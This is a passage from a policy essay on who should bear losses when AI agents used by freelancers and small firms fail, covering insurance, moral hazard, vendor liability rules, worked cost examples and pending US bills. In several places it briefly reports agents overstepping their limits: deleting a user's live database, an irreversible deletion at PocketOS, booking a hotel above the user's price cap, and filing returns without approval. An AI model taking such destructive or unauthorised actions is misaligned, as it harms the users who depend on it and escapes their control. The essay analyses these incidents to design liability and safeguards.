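An insurer can learn little from one freelancer's log about how often her agent fails, because in the earlier example most years' logs would contain no failures. It would have to judge her by her agent's behavior, such as how often it files a return without approval, and compare that with thousands of similar logs.

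That comparison works only when the jobs are similar. Xu and colleagues prove that the number of past jobs needed rises in proportion to the number of features in the logs, and conclude that insurers can price an agent this way only if it has a defined role and limited permissions. An agent that only prepares tax returns might qualify, but many small users have a general assistant that also answers email and books trains, which would not qualify.

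The vendor or the model's developer is better placed to supply the data. Trout and colleagues expect insurers to begin with audits and frequent tests, which they admit will cost too much for many customers. Later, model developers and cloud companies would tell insurers directly which model a customer uses, whether its safety filters are on, how often its agent moves money, and similar details. Cyber insurance has developed similarly, with automated scans and data from cloud companies letting insurers sell more policies to small firms.

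A bookkeeper might still refuse to share the logs. They could contain clients' tax records, and an insurer could use the logs to reject a claim as well as to set a price. The vendor would also be reporting on failures of its own product. But someone who shares logs can more easily prove what the agent did, and may get a lower premium.

### When insurance makes people less careful

Insurance can weaken the reason to avoid a loss, a problem known as moral hazard. The bookkeeper's ten-minute checks cost $400 a year in time and prevent an average of 0.3 wrong returns. Whether they are worth doing depends on the policy:

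- No insurance: each wrong return costs the bookkeeper $3,700, so the checks save $1,110.
- Full cover for the client's $2,500 claim: the bookkeeper bears only the $1,200 of lost time, so the checks save $360.
- The same cover with a $1,000 deductible: the bookkeeper bears $2,200, so the checks save $660.

With full cover, a bookkeeper who thinks only about money stops checking the agent's work. The deductible makes checking worthwhile again, but it does not make the bookkeeper more careful than someone without insurance. To achieve that, the insurer has to charge careful customers less or refuse careless ones.

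*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) gives two conditions for an insurer's efforts to reduce risk to outweigh moral hazard. Customers must have been taking too little care before they were insured, and the insurer must work hard enough to correct this. Trout applies these conditions to the companies that build the most advanced AI models, but they also suit freelancers. Many freelancers meet the first condition because they could never pay for a large loss. A premium that fell when they took more care would give them a reason to prevent one. But people who expect to escape the loss have little reason to buy insurance unless a law or a client requires it.

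The second condition is harder to meet for small users. Trout finds that insurers put much more effort into reducing losses for large commercial clients than for consumers and small businesses, because of the cost of dealing with each customer. If supervision cut expected claims by a third, it would save $50,000 on the large firm's policy and $500 on the freelancer's. An insurer that spent $600 a year supervising the freelancer would lose money on that supervision.

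Insurers that exclude AI losses have no reason to supervise anyone's agents, and more than 60 insurance groups had filed to adopt such exclusions, according to Phillips (2026) in *Viewpoint*.

### What cyber insurance shows

Cyber insurers have had decades to make their customers safer, and Trout and colleagues think the best of them have succeeded. Among the 20 largest American cyber insurance groups, the quartile with the lowest loss ratios averaged 29%, more than 20 points below the market. The gap between the best and worst quartiles grew from 53 points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware attacks surged. Trout and colleagues argue that accurate pricing alone can't explain differences this large.

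This is weak evidence that insurers reduced harm. A low loss ratio can result from fewer attacks, but also from higher premiums or customers who would have been safe anyway. Sorting insurers by loss ratio also guarantees some gap between the best and worst quarters of the group, even if the insurers differ only by luck.

Trout and colleagues cite a survey of German businesses in which cyber losses rose over four years by about 70% among insured businesses and by about 250% across the economy. Insurers may have helped limit their customers' losses, but businesses that buy cyber insurance may also already take security more seriously.

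Other research is less favourable. Trout cites a 2021 study by Talesh and Cunningham, who found that insurers' growing use of data and technology had changed their behaviour very little. He also cites Schwarcz and Wolff, who found that cyber insurers hire lawyers who help customers hide damaging information, which reduces legal liability but can increase the risk of harm. Competition also weakens insurers' demands. Trout and colleagues think insurers could have lessened the ransomware surge by insisting earlier on basic protections, such as a second login step.

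Agent insurance might avoid one problem with cyber insurance. Criminals may attack more often if they know that insurers will pay ransoms, but a bookkeeper's insurance doesn't give an agent a reason to deduct an invoice twice.

Car insurance may be a better model for small users, because car insurers have helped make cars safer as well as monitoring drivers. Trout cites strong evidence that people drive less carefully when they have insurance. Yet American car insurers paid for an institute that crash-tests vehicles and publishes the results. The risk of serious injury or death in a rollover was 27% lower in cars from 2010 to 2016 than in those from the late 1990s. Trout and colleagues credit much of this to design changes that the ratings prompted, and drivers benefited from those changes without having to send anyone a log.

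Trout and colleagues suggest a similar score for agents, based on their safeguards, their stress-test results and how well the organisation using them manages risk. The part of the score that covers the agent itself could help a freelancer choose one even if she never bought insurance. But insurers would have to keep repeating the tests, because a vendor can change an agent overnight, whereas a car stays much the same for years after it passes a crash test.

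## Should vendors bear the losses that remain?

When an agent fails, a small user can usually recover very little from the vendor, and may find insurance too narrow or too expensive. Lawmakers could make the vendor pay instead. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The vendor can prevent many failures more cheaply than its users can.
2. The vendor knows how often its agent fails, and users don't.
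3. The vendor can spread the losses over all its customers by raising its price.
4. A vendor that doesn't pay for failures spends too little on preventing them.

The premise about prevention draws on the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident costs should fall on the party that can avoid them most cheaply, often called the least-cost avoider. That party then has a reason to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of preventing it, even if nobody has behaved badly. The vendor is sometimes that party, as when Anthropic's automated check blocked far more dangerous commands than its human testers did.

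The vendor also learns more from failures. If each of 100,000 users has a 1% chance of a serious failure each year, the vendor can expect 1,000 a year, while the average user would wait a century for one. This advantage is smaller for silent errors, since a vendor's logs may show that an agent deducted two invoices but not that both were for the same machine. Users who could claim compensation would have more reason to report such errors.

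Amir, Chriki and Omer (2026) argue in *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* that when an AI legal tool for people without lawyers works for most users, its good average results can make its worst failures hard to see. Its provider then has less reason to improve it or admit its limits. They compare this to the used-car market, where sellers gain little from offering better cars if buyers can't recognise them.

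The premise that vendors spend too little is the hardest to establish. Replit separated test databases from live ones after its agent deleted Lemkin's data, and Railway patched its old deletion command after the PocketOS incident, but both failures had already become public. Errors that no one notices don't damage a vendor's reputation, so concern for reputation probably does less to prevent them. No study has measured whether vendors spend too little overall.

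### A confirmation step that the vendor won't build

Suppose an agent has 100,000 users, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing $20,000 because the agent takes an irreversible action by mistake. Expected losses are $20 million a year. The vendor could add a confirmation step that shows the user a plain summary of each irreversible action and waits for the user to agree. The step would cost $3 million a year and prevent 70% of the losses, or $14 million.

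Users could get the same protection by paying someone to check the agent's work, but this would cost $400 per user. No sensible user would pay that to avoid an average loss of $140. The vendor can provide the protection for $30 per user, so it is the least-cost avoider.

But the vendor's terms cap its liability at $240 a user, so without the step it pays at most 1,000 × $240 = $240,000 a year. The step would cut that by 70%, saving the vendor $168,000, but it would cost $3 million, so the vendor doesn't build it.

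If the vendor had to pay every loss in full, the step would save it $14 million. The vendor would build the step, pay $6 million for the failures that still happened, and add $90 a year to each subscription to cover both costs. The average user would pay $90 to avoid an expected loss of $200.

In principle, the vendor could sell the step without any change in the law, because users would get $140 of protection for $30. But users would have to trust the vendor's figures of 1% and 70%.

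The example also assumes that the confirmation step works. If users refused only 13.6% of the mistaken actions, as Anthropic's testers did, the step would cost $3 million and prevent only $2.7 million of losses. Full liability would then give a vendor good reason to look for an automated check instead, but a law that simply required confirmation prompts would not.

### When the user can prevent the loss more cheaply

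Now suppose half of the losses happen only because the agent can reach live credentials (passwords or tokens for real systems) that its task doesn't require. A user can keep them somewhere else for $20 a year in time and effort. The vendor can't see where its users store their credentials, so the user is the least-cost avoider of these losses.

A user who bears the whole loss saves an average of $100 a year by spending $20 on the precaution, which is a good reason to take it if they know about the risk. Crane didn't know what his token could do. A user whom the vendor fully compensates would save nothing by spending the $20. If everyone stopped taking the precaution, yearly losses would rise from $10 million to $20 million, and the vendor would recover the difference through its prices. The fully insured bookkeeper is an example of the same moral hazard.

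Supporters of vendor liability can reply that money never makes up for everything. Crane got his data back but still lost a weekend. In this example, however, the precaution is worth $20 only if each failure costs the user at least $4,000 that the vendor doesn't repay. At $60 an hour, that is 67 hours of unpaid work, which is more than a weekend.

A better reply is that vendors can often take precautions on the user's behalf. Replit, for example, now separates test databases for its customers. If a vendor can keep live credentials away from its agent for less than $20 a user, the vendor becomes the least-cost avoider of those losses too.

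Splitting each loss between the vendor and the user may not get both sides to take care. Suppose the two precautions work independently, so that together they leave 15% of the losses, or $3 million. Having both is then worthwhile, because precautions and losses cost a total of $8 million a year, compared with $9 million with only the confirmation step, $12 million if users only keep their credentials away from the agent, and $20 million with neither.

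If the vendor pays a fixed amount M towards each $20,000 loss, two conditions must hold:

- With careful users, the step prevents 350 failures a year, so the vendor gains from building it only if 350 × M is at least $3 million. M must be at least $8,571.
- With the step in place, keeping credentials away lowers a user's risk by 0.15 percentage points, so it is worth $20 only if 0.15% × ($20,000 − M) is at least $20. M can be at most $6,667.

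No value of M meets both conditions, because each side gains less from being careful when the other already is. A rule can get both sides to take precautions only if it depends on what each side did.

### Careful users, reckless users and the price

In 1987, the Yale law professor George Priest argued that American courts had turned product liability into a form of insurance that customers were forced to buy. Everyone paid for it through the product's price, however much they stood to lose. As low-risk buyers left, the price rose for those who remained, and some products disappeared. Priest also thought the system was unfair to poorer people, who paid the same price as high earners but received less compensation for lost income.

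His objection applies to agents. Suppose that 80,000 of the 100,000 users give the agent light work and have a 0.25% chance of the $20,000 loss, while 20,000 give it riskier work and have a 4% chance. The average chance is still 1%. If the vendor is fully liable and builds the confirmation step, everyone pays an extra $90 instead of bearing an expected loss of $50 for light users and $800 for heavy users. If all the light users left, the extra charge would rise to $390 for each heavy user.

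As with insurance, the light users with the most savings are the most likely to leave. The freelancer in the insurance example, who has $40,000, would pay up to $149 to avoid a 0.25% chance of losing $20,000. An equally cautious person with $200,000 would pay at most $59 and prefer a cheaper agent without the protection. The objection is therefore strongest for users who could absorb the failure anyway.

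Full liability could also make small users pay for the much larger losses of companies on the same plan, though a cap on what each customer can claim would reduce this subsidy.

The vendor can also charge by risk, such as a fee for each tax return, because it sees what its agent does. Some small users might then be unable to afford the feature they need. The extra $90 a year would raise the price of a $20 monthly plan by 38%.

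Some cancellations would be beneficial. An agent does more harm than good if it is worth only $5 a month more to a user than its present price and its failures cost someone an average of $7.50 a month. But a price that includes other people's risks will also drive away users for whom the agent is worthwhile.

### Vendors without money and agents without vendors

Suppose the vendor is a start-up with $2 million in assets. It would owe $20 million without the confirmation step and $6 million with it. Either amount would bankrupt it, so its owners gain nothing by building the step. Without the step, its customers would recover at most ten cents on the dollar.

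Amir and colleagues cite the economist Steven Shavell's general point that a company has no financial reason to worry about liability beyond what it can pay. They think the problem is acute for AI legal services, because early-stage companies with little money can serve thousands of people.

Liability could even give such companies an advantage. A solvent vendor has to add $90 to its price, while one that expects to go bankrupt after a bad year can avoid the increase. Small users looking for a cheap agent might then choose the vendor least able to compensate them. Compulsory insurance would make both vendors include the cost of failures in their prices.

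Some agents have no vendor. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model so that anyone can run it. A freelancer who downloads one for free and connects it to her bank account has chosen the tools and set the permissions herself, like someone who wires their own house. It is hard to argue that the developer should pay for her mistakes. However, many small users get an open-weight model inside a paid product, and the company selling that product could be liable like any other vendor.

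### Who pays under each design

The table compares several possible rules for the example with 100,000 users. Under strict liability the vendor pays without proof of fault, whereas under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, in this case by not building the confirmation step. The row on acts outside the user's instructions assumes that half of the failures are such acts.

| Rule | Does the vendor build the step? | Do users keep credentials away? | Who pays for the remaining losses? | Precautions plus losses |
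|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability cap of $240 | No | Yes | Users pay nearly all of $10 million | $12 million |
| Strict liability for every failure | Yes | No | Vendor pays $6 million | $9 million |
| Strict liability, but nothing for users who leave credentials within reach | Yes | Yes | Vendor pays $3 million | $8 million |
| Negligence | Yes | Yes | Users pay $3 million | $8 million |
| Liability for acts outside the user's instructions | Yes | No | Vendor and users pay $3 million each | $9 million |
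| Minimum cap of $10,000 for small customers | Yes | No | Vendor and users pay $3 million each | $9 million |
| Compulsory insurance, with lower premiums for safer agents | Yes | No | Insurer pays $6 million | $9 million plus the insurer's costs |
| Compensation fund paid for by a flat levy on vendors | No | No | Fund pays $20 million | $20 million plus running costs |

A negligence rule costs as little in total as any other rule, but it leaves users with all the remaining risk. Each year, 150 of them lose $20,000 each even though everyone is careful. Strict liability with an exception for careless users leads to the same precautions and the same number of failures, but it spreads the $3 million in losses over all subscribers, at $30 each. Many small users would probably rather pay the $30 than risk losing $20,000.

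The figures assume that every victim claims and that courts can tell who was careful. If only one victim in ten claimed, a safeguard costing $3 million would bring the vendor only $1.4 million of benefit under full strict liability, so the vendor wouldn't build it. A quick claims process may therefore matter as much as the legal standard. Under negligence, a user would have to show what a reasonable vendor would have built, and an expert's report could use up much of the $20,000.

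The exception for careless users would also cause disputes, such as whether Crane should have known what his token could do.

A rule that makes vendors liable for acts outside the user's instructions is easier to apply when the instructions are precise. The vendor would have to pay for the $520 hotel room, because the traveller had set a limit of $250. The rule probably wouldn't help the bookkeeper, whose agent was supposed to file the return but got it wrong.

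A minimum cap must be high enough to change the vendor's decision. At $5,000, the vendor would save $1.75 million by building the step for careful users, which isn't enough to justify it. The $10,000 minimum works in the example, but lawmakers would have to choose one figure for many agents without knowing what each precaution costs.

The compensation fund does worst in the table because a vendor pays the same levy whether or not it builds the step. The fund could still pay users whose vendor has gone bankrupt. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) reviews schemes of this kind for AI harms that cross borders. They include no-fault payments for injuries from COVID-19 vaccines and America's nuclear insurance system, created in 1957, in which reactor operators buy private insurance backed by the government.

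Tran finds considerable academic support for compensating people harmed by AI without proof of fault, but far less for having the state underwrite the payments. With state underwriting, AI companies would keep their profits while the public covered their losses. Tran considers only harm to third parties, such as the furniture restorer, so the argument for a fund doesn't automatically extend to a bookkeeper who loses a database.

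### The $50 limit on card fraud

Supporters of vendor liability can point to credit cards. In the 1960s, American banks mailed people unrequested cards, and a thief could run up bills on a card before its owner knew it existed. In 1970, Congress banned these mailings and limited a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Card companies later built systems that check each payment for signs of fraud within seconds, and credit cards became more popular.

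This sequence doesn't prove that the limit caused the investment, because computers also became much cheaper. Disputes over cash machine withdrawals provide somewhat better evidence. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) describes how American banks had to prove that a customer who disputed a withdrawal was wrong, while customers in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands had to prove their case against the bank. The American banks suffered less fraud, even though they spent less on security. Countries differ in many other ways, but we would expect this result if banks are more careful when they pay for mistakes.

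The card rules also suggest how to treat small firms. The $50 limit covers business cards, but an organisation that gives cards to ten or more employees can agree different terms with the card company. A similar rule for agents would protect freelancers automatically and leave large firms to negotiate their own terms with vendors.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. A bank usually has to find out who made a payment, while a vendor would often have to find out what the user wanted. Someone who regrets buying a suitcase could claim that the agent misunderstood. Users can also do more to prevent agents' mistakes than cardholders can do to stop a distant thief.

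Card companies can limit their losses too. They set a credit limit, charge a percentage of each purchase and pass many fraud losses to merchants. An agent's vendor, by contrast, may earn the same $20 whether the agent renames a folder or destroys $20,000 worth of records. The precedent therefore applies much better to mistaken payments within a clear limit, the kind of error that American Express has promised to cover, than to deleted data or wrong tax returns.

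### Insuring the provider, or dividing responsibility

Amir and colleagues propose that providers of AI legal services buy insurance that pays users directly. A user would file a standard claim with the insurer without having to prove fault in court. In their example, a court dismisses a $5,000 small claim because of the AI's mistake. The insurer covers the user's $5,000, and the provider bears a $1,000 deductible.

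They would begin with errors that are easy to verify, such as a missed filing deadline, and extend the cover as insurers gained experience. Even for a missed deadline, the loss would have to be estimated. If the user had only a 60% chance of winning the $5,000, the lost claim was worth about $3,000.

The deductible gives the vendor some reason to improve, but perhaps not enough. A deductible of one-fifth would be $4,000 on the $20,000 loss in the earlier example. The confirmation step would save the vendor $2.8 million in deductibles, slightly less than the $3 million the step costs. The insurer would save $11.2 million and would need to pass on only $200,000 of that through a lower premium to make the step worthwhile for the vendor. Amir and colleagues want premiums to follow performance, so the scheme could work if the insurer could measure the improvement.

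The proposal gives users little reason to be careful, because the provider pays the deductible. This matters more for a bookkeeper, who can check a return, than for someone with no legal training, who could hardly have spotted the mistake. The proposal also leaves open whether the insurance should be compulsory. If it were voluntary, the providers with the least to lose would probably be the last to buy it.

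Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, approach liability through a different question, whether an online platform should be able to stop customers from using agents in their own accounts. They propose that an independent body certify agents that keep logs, stay within their permissions and let users withdraw access at any time. A platform could not refuse a certified agent merely because it was software.

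Zhang and Xu would make whoever is best placed to prevent or control a risk responsible for it. An agent's provider would be responsible for acts the user did not authorise, unsafe automation under the provider's control and missing logs. The platform would be responsible for negligent security in its own systems. Account holders would be responsible for fraudulent instructions and for knowingly overriding required warnings or confirmations. Zhang and Xu acknowledge that their economic model does not lead to one particular liability rule, so these are suggestions rather than results of the model.

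Under their principles, the agent's vendor would probably be responsible for the PocketOS deletion, which went far outside a routine task, and Railway would share the blame if its security was negligent. Grigorev's case is harder because he approved the deletion, although he did so trusting the agent's reasoning rather than knowingly defying a warning. The duplicate tax deduction is also difficult because the agent had permission to prepare the return.

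Zhang and Xu would require extra confirmation before an agent makes an irreversible payment, deletes important data or submits a legally binding document. They also suggest that providers of high-risk agents buy insurance or post a bond, which would help when a vendor can't pay. But if a confirmation moves the loss to the user, the vendor has a reason to ask for as many as possible. Since people approve most prompts, a signed approval may be very weak evidence that anyone read the prompt.

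### Bills in Congress

American courts have started to apply product liability to AI under existing law. In a case over a teenager's suicide, a court allowed a claim that the design of Character.AI's chatbot app was defective to proceed, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. A claim over a wrong invoice would be harder to win, because American product liability generally doesn't cover purely financial losses.

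The *AI LEAD Act*, which U.S. senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in 2025, would remove that obstacle. Its definition of harm includes financial injury. Developers, including anyone who designs or codes the product, would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about quality. They would also be strictly liable for products that are defective and unreasonably dangerous.

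The bill would make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limited this liability, so a user could challenge a $240 cap on a $20,000 loss. Victims could recover lawyers' fees and would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. Both rules would help small users harmed by silent errors.

Even so, the AI LEAD Act would not make vendors pay for every failure. A user who claims a design is defective normally has to show that the developer could have chosen a reasonable alternative. The confirmation step would be one, since it costs $3 million and prevents $14 million of losses. Once the vendor had built it, users who still suffered a loss would probably have no claim unless they could point to another defect, so most of the remaining risk would stay with them.

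The bill's findings mention small businesses, and its definition of a claimant includes companies, but its list of those who may sue names only individuals and public officials. A sole trader could probably sue, but a company such as PocketOS might not be able to.

Under another provision, a court may hold the deployer, here the bookkeeper, liable to the same extent as the developer if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The restorer could then collect from the bookkeeper for a defect in the agent, and the bookkeeper's right to recover the money from a bankrupt vendor would be worth little. The rule protects the restorer by making a small business liable for a product it did not make.

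Three bills or drafts from autumn 2026 concentrate on other kinds of harm or set a higher bar:

- Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of agents liable for hacking incidents, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Hawley had described a plan to make AI firms liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. An agent that deducts an invoice twice hasn't hacked anyone.
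- Congresswoman Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers over harm from agents, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. This might help the restorer, but its focus on third parties offers less to the bookkeeper whose own database disappears.
- Senate negotiators were also discussing a law that would put responsibility on technology companies to design safe AI products, as Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported. The draft would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Depending on its wording, it might therefore remove protections such as California's ban on blaming the agent.

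At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He also thought existing state law and the Federal Trade Commission's powers could already support claims.

Eastland (2026) reported in October, in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, that the Trump administration also favours relying on existing liability law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argued that existing law would work better than new rules. But few precedents show whether the developer or the user should pay when an agent causes harm. In its policy framework, the White House opposes open-ended liability and would not hold developers responsible for other people's misuse of their tools, according to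 The Fulcrum. A vendor might describe Crane's stray token as such misuse.

A separate draft, the Trump America AI Act, would impose a duty on both developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. It would override some state AI rules but let states adopt stronger protections, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). A duty on deployers could help the restorer but also give the bookkeeper more to do.

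These proposals will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before the current session ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November's elections and are preparing bills that include company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Trump could veto those bills, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.

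### A model law for the states

States could act without Congress. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a model bill for state legislatures, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. It would treat the most capable AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers. Its premise, that these developers are best placed to prevent harm, resembles Calabresi's.

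Under the model bill, a court deciding whether a model is defective would consider whether it let people approve individual actions and whether they could realistically use that control. A prompt that almost everyone approves without reading would not be enough to clear the developer. Developers would also have to keep logs and test results for six years, and a court could draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them.

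The bill would cancel contract terms that limit claims under it or make other companies cover the developer's liability. A Future of Life Institute summary presents this as protecting small and medium-sized firms from "predatory contracts". But the bill counts anyone who uses a covered model as a deployer, and deployers can be liable for all of a harm they helped cause. A bookkeeper who filed a return without checking it might have to pay the restorer in full and then seek a share from a much larger company.

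Each state's existing product liability law would also determine which losses are recoverable under the bill. In most states, that could exclude the restorer's tax penalty and a mistaken payment, unless another legal claim covered them. The Future of Life Institute's companion bill would remove the need to prove a defect, but only for catastrophic harm, so it would not cover a small business's ordinary losses.
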